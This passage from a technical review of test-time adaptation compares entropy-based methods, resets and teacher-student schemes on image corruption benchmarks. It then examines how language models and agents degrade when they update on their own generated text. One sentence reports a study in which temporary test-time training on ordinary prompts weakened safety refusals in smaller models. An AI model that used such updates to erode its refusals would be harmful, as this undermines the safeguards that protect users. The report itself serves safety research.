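| Largest loss on one corruption, ResNet-50 | – | 2.7 points | 7.9 points |
| Time for 50,000 pictures | – | 55,980 s | 115 s |

On the transformer, SAR gained almost three times as much as MEMO and was better on all 15 corruptions. On the ResNet, it was also nearly 500 times as fast, taking about 2 milliseconds per picture against MEMO's 1.1 seconds. MEMO has to adapt to the corruption from scratch for each picture, while SAR keeps its updates from earlier pictures.

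On the ResNet, though, SAR lowered accuracy under fog from 33.6% to 25.7%, while MEMO never lowered accuracy by more than 2.7 points. When the images arrived in class order, MEMO still averaged 31.3%, whereas SAR's average fell below the source model's when SAR ran through all 15 corruptions without a reset.

The two methods also differ in their losses and filters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of keeping updates. The rotation experiments of Sun and colleagues come closer because they used the same loss for online and episodic updates, and the online updates again gained far more. Both comparisons used thousands of consecutive images with the same corruption, which favours keeping what the model has learned.

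Changing the input instead of the weights also avoids lasting damage. DDA uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to make each test picture look more like the training data. It scored 36.1% on the transformer and took 146,220 seconds on the ResNet, or almost 3 seconds per picture.

### The two phases of entropy minimisation

An online method can help at first and later do harm. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *The Entropy Enigma*, ran Tent on a ResNet-50 for 50,000 steps and tracked the features of the test pictures. They sorted the features into 16 clusters, for 16 broad classes, and measured how well separated the clusters were and how far their centres lay from the average features of the same classes on ordinary ImageNet pictures.

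As Tent kept updating the model, accuracy rose in a first phase and fell in a second. The clusters became better separated in both phases, in more than 98% of cases. They stayed close to the features of ordinary pictures in the first phase but drifted away in the second. The further they drifted, the more accuracy fell, with a correlation of −0.79 across the test datasets. Tent doesn't move the classifier's boundaries, so well-separated clusters don't help if they have drifted. How long the first phase lasts depends on the data, so there is no fixed number of steps after which a developer should stop.

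Press and colleagues also tested whether the first phase depends on the model's correct answers. They removed from the adaptation data every picture that the model initially classified correctly, 45% of the total. They then adapted the model on the rest for up to 1,000 steps and tested it on separate pictures with the same noise. Accuracy rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 when they removed nothing.

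This need not contradict the two-class formula, in which an entropy step on a wrong answer raises the main loss, because the formula describes the effect on the picture that caused the step. Other pictures share its noise but not its mistaken label, so they can benefit from the same change in the features. The model may also have begun to classify some of the removed pictures correctly during the run, and those pictures would then have given useful updates.

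### Periodic resets

Most early tests were too short to show the second phase. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), with 7.5 million pictures per run. Each picture has two corruptions, and over successive pictures one gradually fades while the other grows, as when fog turns to rain. The difficulty stays constant within a run, at one of three levels where a frozen ResNet-50 gets about 34%, 17% or 2% of pictures right.

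The paper's own method, RDumb, restores the source weights every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. Between resets it updates the model with ETA, which is EATA's filtered entropy loss without the penalty on changing important weights. The table compares RDumb with other methods on CCC and on a stream a tenth as long that joins the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions end to end.

| Accuracy (%) | Short stream | CCC, easy | CCC, medium | CCC, hard |
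|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA was the best of the earlier methods on the short stream and among the worst on the two harder long streams. Restoring the weights every 1,000 steps raised its score on the medium level from 1.1% to 38.9%. EATA's penalty also prevented most of the damage, but it slowed learning, and EATA scored lower than ETA on the short stream.

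Resets do little harm here because the model relearns fast. On the corruptions that Press and colleagues set aside for tuning, ETA reached its highest accuracy after about 200 steps, then lost accuracy more slowly than it had gained it. The reset interval hardly mattered as long as it was not too short. Accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 steps, 46.7% with 1,000 and 46.4% with 2,000.

A reset limits how long the damage lasts, but the model can still do worse than the frozen source model between resets. With one transformer on the hard level, RDumb scored 8.0% and the source model scored 9.3%. Across nine network architectures, RDumb beat EATA on seven, by an average of 4.5 points, and was slightly worse on the other two.

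### Partial restoration and averaged teachers

CoTTA (Wang, Fink and colleagues, *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, 2022) restores a few weights at a time. It runs two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, which both start from the source weights.

1. The teacher predicts the class probabilities for the current batch. If the source model has low confidence in its own prediction, the program averages the teacher's predictions over several altered copies of each picture.
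2. The student takes a gradient step towards the teacher's predictions. All its weights can change.
3. The teacher's weights θᵗ move slightly towards the student's weights θˢ, so that θᵗ becomes βθᵗ + (1 − β)θˢ, with β usually 0.999.
4. The program picks about 0.1% of the student's weights at random and returns them to their source values.

The averaging is meant to reduce error accumulation, and the random restoration to prevent forgetting. CoTTA restores a random 0.1% of the student's weights at each step, so each weight returns to its source value about once every 1,000 steps. RDumb restores weights equally often, but all at once. On CCC, CoTTA scored 14.9%, 7.7% and 1.1% on the three levels, below the source model each time. This is probably because the other weights and the teacher are still wrong when a weight is restored, so the next updates push it away from its source value again.

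The teacher also drifts. After n steps, the source weights make up only a share βⁿ of its weights, and the rest is an average of past students. With β = 0.999, that share is 37% after 1,000 steps and 0.005% after 10,000. With β = 0.9999, the same decline takes ten times as many steps. The student's errors therefore eventually reach the teacher, whose wrong predictions then train the next student.

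*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* compares a moving teacher with one frozen at the source weights, so that only the student learns. With CoTTA's loss and no random restoration, accuracy on a single pass through ImageNet-C was 27.3% with the moving teacher and 28.8% with the frozen one. Over 20 passes, the averages were 7.9% and 31.3%, compared with 18.0% for the source model. With a contrastive loss, the two teachers did equally well on one pass, but over 20 passes the moving teacher's average fell to 22.1% and the frozen teacher's rose to 36.9%.

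In both cases the decline with a moving teacher began after two or three passes, so the usual single pass would not have shown it. A slower teacher, with β = 0.9999, helped the full CoTTA method beat the frozen teacher over 20 passes, but over 100 passes the method did far worse than the frozen teacher. A frozen teacher is a compromise between keeping and discarding updates, because the student's updates accumulate but the predictions it learns from come from weights that never change.

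### When the same conditions return

A model that keeps its updates can get worse over time even when the same conditions recur, as dusk does for a surveillance camera. Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, ran RoTTA, an online method with a slowly moving teacher, on 20 consecutive passes through CIFAR-10-C. RoTTA did well on the first few passes, but its error then gradually rose above that of the source model.

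They explain the slow decline with a model of two classes, whose inputs are numbers spread around the centres μ₀ and μ₁. The classifier keeps a running estimate of each centre, based on the inputs that it assigns to that class. Let ε be the fraction of inputs assigned to class 0 that really belong to class 1. The estimated centre of class 0 then heads for

(1 − ε) μ₀ + ε μ₁

If the true centres are 4 apart and ε is 0.1, the estimate settles 0.4 away from the correct place, and the damage stops there. But a displaced centre can attract more inputs from class 1. If ε rises to 0.2, the estimate moves on to 0.8, which may raise ε again. Hoang and colleagues show that the drift continues towards collapse if, for long enough,

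ε > 1 − d/|μ₀ − μ₁|

where d is the distance from the estimated centre of class 0 to the true centre of class 1. In the example, d is 3.6 after the first move, so any ε above 0.1 keeps the drift going. At the end, with equally common classes, the estimate lies halfway between the true centres and the model assigns every input to class 0.

This condition does not depend on the update rate, so slower updates delay the collapse but do not prevent it, as with the slower teacher. Hoang and colleagues set ε by hand in their simulation, so their analysis shows how rising errors affect the model but not why the errors begin to rise.

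PeTTA tracks how far the average features of each predicted class have moved from their values on ordinary data. As the distance grows, it strengthens a penalty that holds the weights near the source model and updates the teacher more slowly. This kept the error steady over the 20 passes. The developer has to supply a small unlabelled sample of ordinary inputs to compute the starting values.

### Choosing when and where to reset

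A fixed schedule resets the model regardless of its state. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, compared accuracy over the ten batches before and the ten batches after each RDumb reset on the hard level of CCC. About 60% of the resets raised accuracy, by 4.3 points on average, and the other 40% lowered it by 11.6 points. After a drop, the model needed an average of 214 batches to recover, a fifth of the time until the next reset. Resetting still helped over the whole stream, because ETA without resets reached only 0.3% accuracy.

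Their method, ASR (adaptive and selective reset), restores part of the network when the predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes.

1. For each batch, the program averages the logits of all pictures and turns the averages into probabilities p̂. It then computes the concentration C = Σ p̂(c) log p̂(c), which is −6.9 if 1,000 classes are equally likely and zero if one class has all the probability.
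2. It compares C with a running average of earlier values. If C is higher, it triggers a reset.
3. It restores the layers nearest the output, because errors from wrong training labels tend to appear there first. The further C lies above its average, the more layers it restores.
4. After a reset, the running average starts again from a high value, which gives the model time to settle.
5. On every step, a penalty pulls important weights towards an average of their values from earlier in the stream. This recovers some of what the resets erased. The pull is stronger when the current model often disagrees with the source model.

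The table shows accuracy on CCC with a ResNet-50. ASR and the periodic resets both use ROID's loss. ROID also continually mixes the source weights into the updated ones.

| Accuracy (%) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| PeTTA | 36.9 | 22.6 | 6.0 |
| ROID, no resets | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID, full reset every 1,000 steps | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ROID with ASR | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

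ASR gained one to three points on the easier levels and almost seven on the hard one. PeTTA stayed above the source model throughout but far below ROID, so a method can be stable and still learn little. With a vision transformer, ASR had a smaller lead over periodic resets on the hard level, 28.1% against 25.7%.

Choosing when to reset and which layers to restore both improved ASR's accuracy. In tests on part of CCC, average accuracy over the three difficulty levels was 38.3% with the full method, 35.4% when every reset restored all layers, and 35.9% when resets came every 20,000 steps. About 38% of ASR's resets lowered accuracy at first, but by only 2.5 points on average, and the model recovered within 32 batches. ASR takes 0.2 seconds per batch of 64 images, compared with 0.125 for ROID. Lim and colleagues tuned its settings on a small part of the hard CCC data, which may favour it on that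 benchmark.

Resetting too late hurts accuracy more than resetting too early. On a stream that repeated four severe corruptions 20 times, accuracy fell from 41.6% to 38.1% when each reset was delayed until the concentration had risen well above its average. That is about the same accuracy as without resets, partly because the delay lets damaged weights into the stored average that the penalty uses. In a separate test, extra resets improved the accuracy of a model that was adapting well.

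Resetting at a fixed interval can also fail when conditions change irregularly. Lim and colleagues altered the hard CCC stream so that each corruption lasted for a random length of time. ROID scored 16.5% without resets, 16.0% with periodic resets and 21.6% with ASR.

Among other methods, SAR resets when the average entropy becomes very low, and *Effective Restoration of Source Knowledge in Continual Test Time Adaptation* (2023) describes restoring the source model when a change of conditions is detected. *RDumb++* (2026) watches for sudden changes in the entropy and the distribution of predictions. It gained 3 to 5 points over RDumb on medium CCC streams of a million pictures, and full resets gave larger and steadier gains than partial ones. The results for ASR differ, but the two methods restore different things, since ASR leaves the early layers untouched. The thresholds in RDumb++ still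 need tuning, and the best values may change with the data. The size of the weights would make a poor trigger, because Press and colleagues found that it grew sharply only after accuracy had fallen.

### Why some streams show no decline

There is strong evidence that keeping updates eventually does harm, but some results differ. On the stream of four repeated corruptions, ETA's accuracy rose from 30.6% on the first visit to 35.8% on the twentieth, and CoTTA's rose from 18.8% to 37.2%. RDumb barely changed, from 35.6% to 35.8%, because its resets erased what it had learned. On another stream, which repeated four picture styles and had 109 classes, ETA fell from 41.2% to 34.2% and SAR from 40.9% to 33.1%, close to the source model's 32.5%. Lim and colleagues suspect that predictions become lopsided more easily when there are fewer classes.

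The results disagree partly because the test streams differ in length. Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no collapse in 256 steps without a reset. Their stream showed each of six corruptions for 32 batches at a time, so only two of them appeared a second time. By comparison, a CCC run has about 117,000 steps, and ETA took about 200 steps just to reach its peak.

The order of the corruptions and how fast they change matter too. SLR, a loss similar to entropy that also rewards varied predictions, averaged 22.2% over nine easy CCC runs, with a standard deviation of 18.4 points. The runs differed only in these two respects, so the method must have held up in some and failed in others.

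The effect of the learning rate is harder to judge. Guha Majumdar and Saha used a rate of 0.001 with Adam, while Press and colleagues ran Tent at 0.00025 with SGD. These rates are not comparable because Adam rescales its steps, and the experiments also used different networks and datasets.

The same method can give opposite results on the same benchmark. On the hard level of CCC, Press and colleagues found that EATA scored 8.7%, well above the source model. When Lim and colleagues ran it in a shared code base, it scored 0.8%, below the source model. The two groups' scores for RDumb with the ETA loss were close, at 9.6% and 9.8%. EATA relies on a penalty of the right strength to keep the weights from drifting over more than 100,000 steps, so a small difference in settings could have had a large effect by the end.

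## How stable are language models that update on the text they read and write?

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers, whose updates change their answers but not the images they see next. A language model can also update on text it has written itself, so each update changes the text that the next one learns from. Over a long stream, this loop can ruin a model that improves with the same kind of update on human writing.

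A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each possible next token. Over a whole text, the next-token prediction loss is

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

T is the number of tokens, and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is measured in nats because it uses natural logarithms. A model that gives the right token a probability of 25% has a loss of 1.39 nats, and each extra nat divides the probability by about 2.7.

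When a language model continues a text, the self-supervised loss and the main loss are the same loss computed on different passages. An update that improves the model's fit to one passage can still worsen its prediction of the next. When the model answers a question about the text, the tasks differ as well. In a long contract, for example, most sentences are irrelevant to a question about one clause.

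### Fitting a finished model to one prompt

The simplest design is to train a released model briefly on the user's document. In *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) attach a LoRA adapter to the model and take 16 gradient steps on the next-token loss over short spans of the document. The adapted model then reads the whole document and answers the question, after which it returns to its original weights.

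They first tested whether the choice of spans matters. On LongBench-v2, a set of four-way multiple-choice questions about long documents, a model with 4 billion weights scored 40.4%. Training on random spans lowered the score to 38.9%, while training on spans of similar length picked by GPT-5.5 raised it from 40.4% to 45.9%. GPT-5.5 knew the correct answer when it picked the spans, so 45.9% is an upper limit that no user can reach.

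Their own method has the model itself copy up to eight spans relevant to the question. The table shows the same model's scores on two benchmarks, by document length in thousands of tokens.

| Text used for the update | LongBench-v2, under 64K | LongBench-v2, 64K–128K | LongBench-Pro, under 64K | LongBench-Pro, 64K–128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 30.7 | 55.1 | 41.6 |
| Random spans | 43.6 | 34.2 | 55.0 | 41.0 |
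| Whole document | 45.1 | 32.6 | 55.8 | 40.4 |
| Spans the model picked | 47.7 | 35.3 | 56.2 | 42.0 |

A second model of 8 billion weights brings the number of comparisons to eight. Updating on random spans lowered the score in four of them, and updating on the whole document lowered it in three. Updating on spans the model picked itself raised the score in all eight, by 0.4 to 4.6 points. Picking the spans that were hardest for the model to predict worked less well, scoring 46.7% and 31.9% on LongBench-v2. Text can be hard to predict because of odd formatting or rare names, which are little help in answering the question.

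Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, restrict which weights change. Their starting point is attention, the mechanism by which a language model looks back at earlier tokens. Each earlier token has a key, the current token has a query, and the match between them gives a score that the model turns into a share of attention. If the relevant token outscores each of m irrelevant ones by Δ, its share is

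1 / (1 + m·e^(−Δ))

With Δ = 5, the share is 13% among 1,000 irrelevant tokens and 0.15% among 100,000. The lead Δ must grow with the logarithm of the document's length to keep the share constant.

Their method, qTTT, therefore updates only the matrices that produce the queries, to widen this lead. It reads the document once, stores the keys and values, and reuses them in every step. Updating all the weights would make the stored keys and values out of date, and they estimate that a single such step on 100,000 tokens takes as much computation as writing 120,000 tokens.

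Bansal and colleagues report that qTTT raised the scores of a model with 4 billion weights by an average of 12.6 points on parts of LongBench-v2 and 14.1 points on parts of ZeroScrolls, another long-document benchmark. When Zhu and colleagues ran qTTT on a different version of that model, its score fell 2 points on the shorter LongBench-v2 documents and rose 3.3 points on the longer ones. The two studies used different model versions and different selections of tasks, so the large gains may not carry over.

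Both methods are episodic, so a bad update affects only one answer. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) found in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* that such a temporary update on an ordinary prompt weakened refusals in some smaller models, but hardly at all in the two larger ones they tested.

### Training a model to learn while it reads

Ordinary pretraining prepares a model for use with fixed weights and does not ensure that a gradient step during use will help. A second design therefore trains the model for those steps in advance.

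In 2024, Yu Sun and colleagues introduced the test-time training layer, an early way for a language model to update on the text it processes. It replaces an attention layer with a small network whose weights change as the model reads. For each token, the layer computes a key and a value, then takes one gradient step to train the small network to predict the value from the key. The layer retrieves stored values for a later token by passing that token's query through the updated network.

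A linear example shows how a new token can change what such a memory has already stored. W starts at (0, 0), the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 1. After a token with key (1, 0) and value 3, W is (3, 0), and the key (1, 0) retrieves 3. A second token with key (0.6, 0.8) and value 5 moves W to (4.92, 2.56). The second key now retrieves 5, but the first retrieves 4.92 instead of 3 because the keys overlap.

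In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) replace the separate loss for each layer with next-token prediction for the whole model. They train the model in two nested loops.

1. The program takes a training document and cuts it into batches of about 1,000 tokens. The model starts with weights W₀.
2. The model predicts the first batch, and the program records the loss ℓ₁(W₀).
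3. In the inner loop, the program takes one gradient step on that loss, which gives W₁ = W₀ − η∇ℓ₁(W₀).
4. The model predicts the second batch with W₁. The program records ℓ₂(W₁), takes another step, and continues to the end of the document.
5. In the outer loop, the program averages all the recorded losses and adjusts W₀ to lower that average. To do so, it has to differentiate through every inner step.
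6. During use, only the inner loop runs.

Ordinary pretraining would minimise the average of ℓ₁(W₀), ℓ₂(W₀) and so on, all computed with the starting weights W₀. The outer loop also favours weights at which the gradients of successive passages agree, for the same reason as in MT3. In a toy model without attention, taking inner steps from ordinarily trained weights was barely better than taking none, while taking them from meta-trained weights performed nearly as well as a model with full attention.

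The method needed several restrictions to train stably. An update on a single token can become very large by chance, which is one reason the method updates on batches of tokens. The model predicted worse with larger batches, and smaller ones were too unstable for experiments. The inner loop updates only MLP layers, which process each token separately, and only those in the last quarter of the network. Updating the embeddings, attention layers or normalisation layers made the outer loop unstable, although normalisation layers are the usual choice in image models. Each updated block also has a second MLP layer that stays fixed, to preserve what the model learned in pretraining.

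On documents of 128,000 tokens, the model with 3 billion weights predicted text better than one with full attention and read it 2.7 times as fast. It attends directly only to the last 8,000 tokens and relies on its weights for the rest, which loses detail. It found a pass key hidden in 128,000 tokens only 6% of the time, compared with 99% for full attention.

Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, adapt released models with some extra pretraining instead of training from scratch. At test time, their method replaces gradient steps with a single calculation. For selected layers, it finds the change ΔW that minimises

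‖Y − (W + ΔW)X‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

where X holds the layer's activations at each position of the prompt and Y holds targets computed from the model's internal state at the next position. The second term keeps the change small. The program restores W after each answer. On RULER, a set of synthetic retrieval tasks, four released models gained between 2.9 and 4.1 points, and their scores on general knowledge tests stayed about the same overall. An earlier method with the same extra data and computation did not beat the released models, so the extra pretraining alone probably does not explain the gain.

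### When the model writes its own training text

Nearly all the updates in these experiments used text that people had prepared. Tandon and colleagues also let their model write 8,000 tokens and update on them, and another language model predicted this text better than text from the full-attention model. That run included only about eight updates on the model's own text.

In theory, such updates could be harmless. If a program samples the next token from exactly the probabilities the model computes, the average gradient step on the sample is zero, because the model already matches the source of the data. But most programs adjust the probabilities before sampling. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, and top-p sampling drops the least likely ones. The table shows a model that gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5%. The average push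 on each token's logit is its sampling probability minus the probability the model gave it.

| Sampling rule | Sampling probabilities (%) | Average push on the logits |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 60, 35, 5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Top-p at 95% | 63.2, 36.8, 0 | +0.03, +0.02, −0.05 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 67.0, 31.0, 1.9 | +0.07, −0.04, −0.03 |

Sampling at a temperature below 1 makes unlikely tokens rarer, and repeated training on such samples makes them rarer still. *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* (2026) describes a small language model trained on its own samples over many rounds. At temperature 0.7, its loss on held-out text rose by 0.0087 per round, about 90 times as fast as at temperature 1.

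In *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training*, Luo, Li and Ghanem (2026) tested stability within one long stream of text. They used three models built by the method of Tandon and colleagues, with nominal sizes of 125 million, 760 million and 3 billion weights. Each stream had 128 chunks of 1,024 tokens. The first eight came from a book, the model wrote 105, and the other 15 were later passages from the same book, used to measure the model's loss. After each measurement, they restored the weights and the attention memory so that the test passages did not affect the rest of the stream.

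Two copies of the model keep the updates from the opening book text. The first also keeps the update from every chunk it writes. The control writes chunks too and keeps them in its attention window, but discards the updates from them. Harm here is the first copy's rise in loss on real text minus the control's.

Across six books with five random seeds each, keeping the updates added 3.01, 6.00 and 0.40 nats to the loss for the three models. The table gives the losses for the smaller two. The fourth column is from another control, in which a frozen copy of the starting model writes every chunk and the model being updated only learns from those chunks.

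| Loss on real text (nats) | Start | End, updates discarded | End, updates kept, frozen copy writes | End, updates kept, model writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million weights | 3.35 | 3.38 | 3.44 | 6.39 |
| 760 million weights | 2.79 | 2.94 | 3.01 | 8.94 |

A loss of 2.94 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 19 for the right token, and a loss of 8.94 to about 1 in 7,600. The updating copy stayed close to the control for the first 8,000 tokens of its own text, so the short test by Tandon and colleagues would not have revealed the damage. The largest model was damaged least, but it had a different training history from the others, and three sizes are too few to show whether the damage shrinks with scale.

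Having a frozen model write the text removed more than 98% of the damage at both sizes. Most of the damage therefore arises when the updates can also change the text that comes next, not simply because a model wrote the text. By the end, a measure of repeated four-token sequences had reached 0.99 in the copy that learned from its own text, compared with 0.02 in the control.

The size of the weight change did not predict harm. In a separate comparison of the smallest model on eight books, the weights moved by 0.9% of the length of the weight vector when the model learned from its own text, and the final loss was 6.51. They moved by 1.4% when it learned from the frozen copy's text, with a final loss of 3.75, and by 1.8% when it learned from real text, with a final loss of 3.32. A penalty on distance from the source model, which several image methods use, would have restrained the most useful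 updates most.

Luo and colleagues also separated the effect of reading bad text from the effect of learning from it. They recorded a degraded stream and gave it to copies of the smallest model that had adapted to other books. Reading the stream without updating raised the loss on real text by 1.61 nats, and reading it with updates raised it by 3.87. The 2.27-nat difference is the damage stored in the weights, which remains after the text has left the attention window. For the largest model, this damage was 0.19 nats.

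### Updates on real and on generated text

The same kind of update can help when people wrote the text. On 11 books, where the text was fixed in advance, the smallest model's final loss was 0.034 nats lower when it kept its updates than when it made none. The contrast is larger for Qwen3-4B, a released model not trained for test-time updates. Luo and colleagues updated one weight matrix in each of its last four layers with the Adam optimiser.

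| Learning rate | Rise in loss from updates on its own text | Fall in loss from updates on real text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.026 (95% interval −0.071 to 0.122) | 0.139 |
| 0.0001 | 1.231 (0.580 to 2.350) | 0.168 |

At the higher rate, updates helped on real text but did serious damage on the model's own text. The lower rate kept most of the gain without clear harm over 128,000 tokens, though harm might still appear in a longer stream. The gains were measured on only two adapted copies. Qwen3-4B also repeated itself heavily before any updates, so its own text was poor training material from the start.

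### Keeping or discarding one update

These comparisons add up the effects of about a hundred updates. To measure the effect of a single update, Luo and colleagues paused the smallest model just before it learned from a generated chunk and made two copies with the same weights and attention memory. Both copies processed the same chunk. One kept its update and the other discarded it, and then both predicted the next passage of real text.

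They ran this comparison on eight books at chunks 1, 33, 65 and 97 of the generated text, after three kinds of earlier history. The table shows the loss of the copy that kept the update minus the loss of the copy that discarded it, so a negative number means the update helped.

| Earlier updates | On the chunk itself | On the next real passage, average | At chunk 1 | At chunk 33 | At chunk 65 | At chunk 97 |
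|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded | −0.137 | +0.005 | +0.006 | +0.004 | +0.004 | +0.004 |
| Kept, frozen copy wrote the text | −0.145 | +0.002 | +0.004 | +0.001 | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Kept, model wrote the text | −0.035 | +0.038 | +0.006 | +0.009 | +0.025 | +0.113 |

In every row, the kept update made the model better at predicting its own chunk and worse at predicting the next real passage, so the self-supervised loss did not reveal the harm. The harm from one update was tiny at first, and it grew about eighteenfold only in the model that had been learning from its own text. Both the weights and the text had changed by then, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

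Gradients explain part of the difference between updates. For each pair of copies, Luo and colleagues computed the cosine between the gradient on the generated chunk and the gradient on the next real passage. They then computed the Spearman correlation between these cosines and the measured harm. This correlation compares rankings, and is −1 if one ranking exactly reverses the other. Each row of the table uses 96 pairs, from eight books, three seeds and four positions.

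| Model size and earlier updates | Average cosine, generated chunk and real passage | Average cosine, two real passages | Rank correlation of cosine with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million, discarded | −0.005 | 0.125 | −0.79 |
| 125 million, kept | −0.093 | 0.481 | −0.50 |
| 760 million, discarded | −0.004 | 0.097 | −0.73 |
| 760 million, kept | −0.103 | 0.481 | −0.63 |

Updates with a lower gradient cosine did more harm in all four settings, as the gradient-agreement condition for short steps predicts. Gradients from two real passages agreed on average. Gradients from a real passage and a generated one were almost unrelated, and they conflicted after the model had been learning from generated text. This may be because the outer loop rewards agreement between passages of human documents and never includes the model's own writing.

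The ranking was weakest after the model had learned from its own text, when the harm is greatest. It also cannot be used as a filter in this form, because computing the cosine requires the real passage on which the harm is measured.

The late damage was concentrated in a few streams. When Luo and colleagues replayed passages from 24 recorded streams to other copies of the model, the damage from learning on the last passages averaged 0.75 nats, but the median was 0.006. The damage exceeded 0.5 nats in 12 of the 72 late comparisons, all from four of the streams. The average over all streams therefore doesn't describe the typical stream, which is fine, or the few that collapse.

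### Limiting the loop

The table shows how much several measures reduced the damage in the smallest model. The gap is the model's final loss on real text minus that of the copy that discarded its updates.

| Measure | Remaining gap (nats) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.01 |
| Sampling from the model's unchanged probabilities | 1.45 |
| Penalty on tokens already used in the chunk | 0.88 |
| Restoring the starting weights every 32 chunks | 1.92 |
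| Restoring the starting weights every 8 chunks | 0.17 |

Sampling from the unchanged probabilities halved the gap, but the loss was still rising quickly at the end. The argument that the average step is zero assumes tiny steps in a fixed context, but in a real stream the steps are larger and the context changes. Frequent resets worked best, as they often do in image models, but resetting every eight chunks kept only 44% of the gain available from updates on real text. Smaller steps also reduced the gain along with the harm. In a separate test, steps a sixteenth of the usual size left about a third of the harm and 45% of the gain.

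Real text also interrupts the loop if it arrives often. Replacing 11 of the 105 generated chunks with evenly spaced real ones cut the harm from 1.19 to 0.44 nats, and replacing 21 cut it to 0.08. When 33 real chunks came in bursts, with up to 12 generated chunks between bursts, the harm was 0.72 nats, ten times as much as with the same number evenly spaced.

Luo and colleagues propose checking each update before keeping it, a procedure they call Settlement.

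1. The program computes the update from a chunk and holds it back.
2. When a separate passage of real text is available, it measures the loss on that passage with the current weights and with the updated ones.
3. It keeps the update only if the loss does not rise.
4. It tests the next waiting update on top of the weights it has just accepted.

The last step matters because updates that are harmless individually can damage the model when combined. In one test on real text, a version that evaluated each of 113 updates against the same starting weights accepted all of them, and their sum left the model 1.09 nats worse than it was with no updates.

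With Settlement, the final gaps were 0.07 nats for the smallest model and −0.02 for the middle one. The program accepted only 22 of 936 updates from generated text for the smallest model and 18 of 312 for the middle one, so the models stayed stable mainly because it rejected most updates. On a stream of real text it accepted 89 of 113 updates, and the gain was slightly larger than from keeping all of them (0.053 against 0.045 nats). If the program has certain information about which text is real, skipping updates on generated text works about as well.

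### Agents over long episodes

A language-model agent works on a task over many turns, writing messages and actions and reading the results. When it gets stuck, it tends to write the same thing again. *No Time Like the Present* studies agents that update a LoRA adapter every five turns on the text they read and write. These updates train the agent on new information while it is making progress, but once it is stuck, they train it further on the behaviour that has already failed.

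The paper measures repetition by the word overlap between the current update text and earlier ones. When a 9-billion-weight model trained on its own messages, the overlap rose early in failed episodes and stayed high, while in successful episodes the model kept producing new text.

The remedy, called aTTT, keeps every update but gives repeated tokens less weight in the loss:

weight = max(0.05, 1/(1 + f))

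Here f is the largest number of times that any three-token sequence containing the token has appeared in earlier updates. A token has a weight of 1 if none of these sequences has appeared before, and 0.2 if the most frequent one has appeared four times. The model can therefore still learn about a new object from a message that names it but otherwise repeats an old phrase.

The main test was ALFWorld, a set of 140 text-based household tasks, such as finding two bars of soap and putting them in the bin. The table gives the success rate of the same 9-billion-weight model, which solved 50.7% of the tasks without updates.

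| Text used for the updates | All tokens at full weight | Skipping repetitive updates | aTTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own messages | 53.1% | 53.8% | 55.7% |
| Responses from the environment | 51.0% | 52.1% | 55.5% |
| A summary of the episode so far | 52.1% | 54.0% | 54.3% |

The gain of 5 points is about seven more tasks out of 140. The standard errors are between 0.7 and 1.9 points, so the advantage of aTTT over unfiltered updates is uncertain in any one row, though it appears in all three. On a set of 150 software repairs, where episodes are longer, aTTT raised success from 35.6% to 38.4% for this model and from 57.8% to 62.7% for one with 27 billion weights. A model with 4 billion weights solved 1.9% of the household tasks without updates and at most 5.5% with any method. Over a long episode, updating seems to help an agent use abilities it already has, but it doesn't supply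 missing ones.

Unfiltered updates did little damage here, probably because the program discards the adapter after every episode, which lasts at most 50 turns and allows about ten updates. When Luo and colleagues tried a similar weighting of repeated tokens on their book streams, it cut the final gap from 2.89 to 1.56 nats. Down-weighting repetition therefore slowed the loop but did not stop it over 100 updates.

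They also ran an agent with 27 billion weights through 274 ALFWorld tasks, carrying its updates over from one task to the next. On the 134 tasks in unfamiliar rooms, the agent succeeded 86.8% of the time without updates. When it kept every update from its own actions, the average fell to 27.6%, and two of the three runs completed none of these tasks. The program had multiplied each update by eight, which makes the failure more likely than with ordinary steps.

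A version of Settlement that kept a batch of updates only if the updated agent completed more practice tasks than the current one had a success rate of 91.0%. Over all 274 tasks, its advantage over no updates was only 1.7 points, well within the spread of the three runs. After every 25 real tasks, the check requires each of the two agents to attempt 20 practice tasks, and it needs a reliable signal of whether each attempt succeeded.

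## When is it better not to adapt, and can this be known without labels?

A program that updates a language model can check whether an update improved the predictions by comparing them with the real text once it arrives. This check is rarely possible for an image classifier, because the correct labels usually aren't provided afterwards. Developers therefore have to decide in advance where updates are worth making, or find a signal that shows during use when updates do harm.

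### Gains and losses by condition

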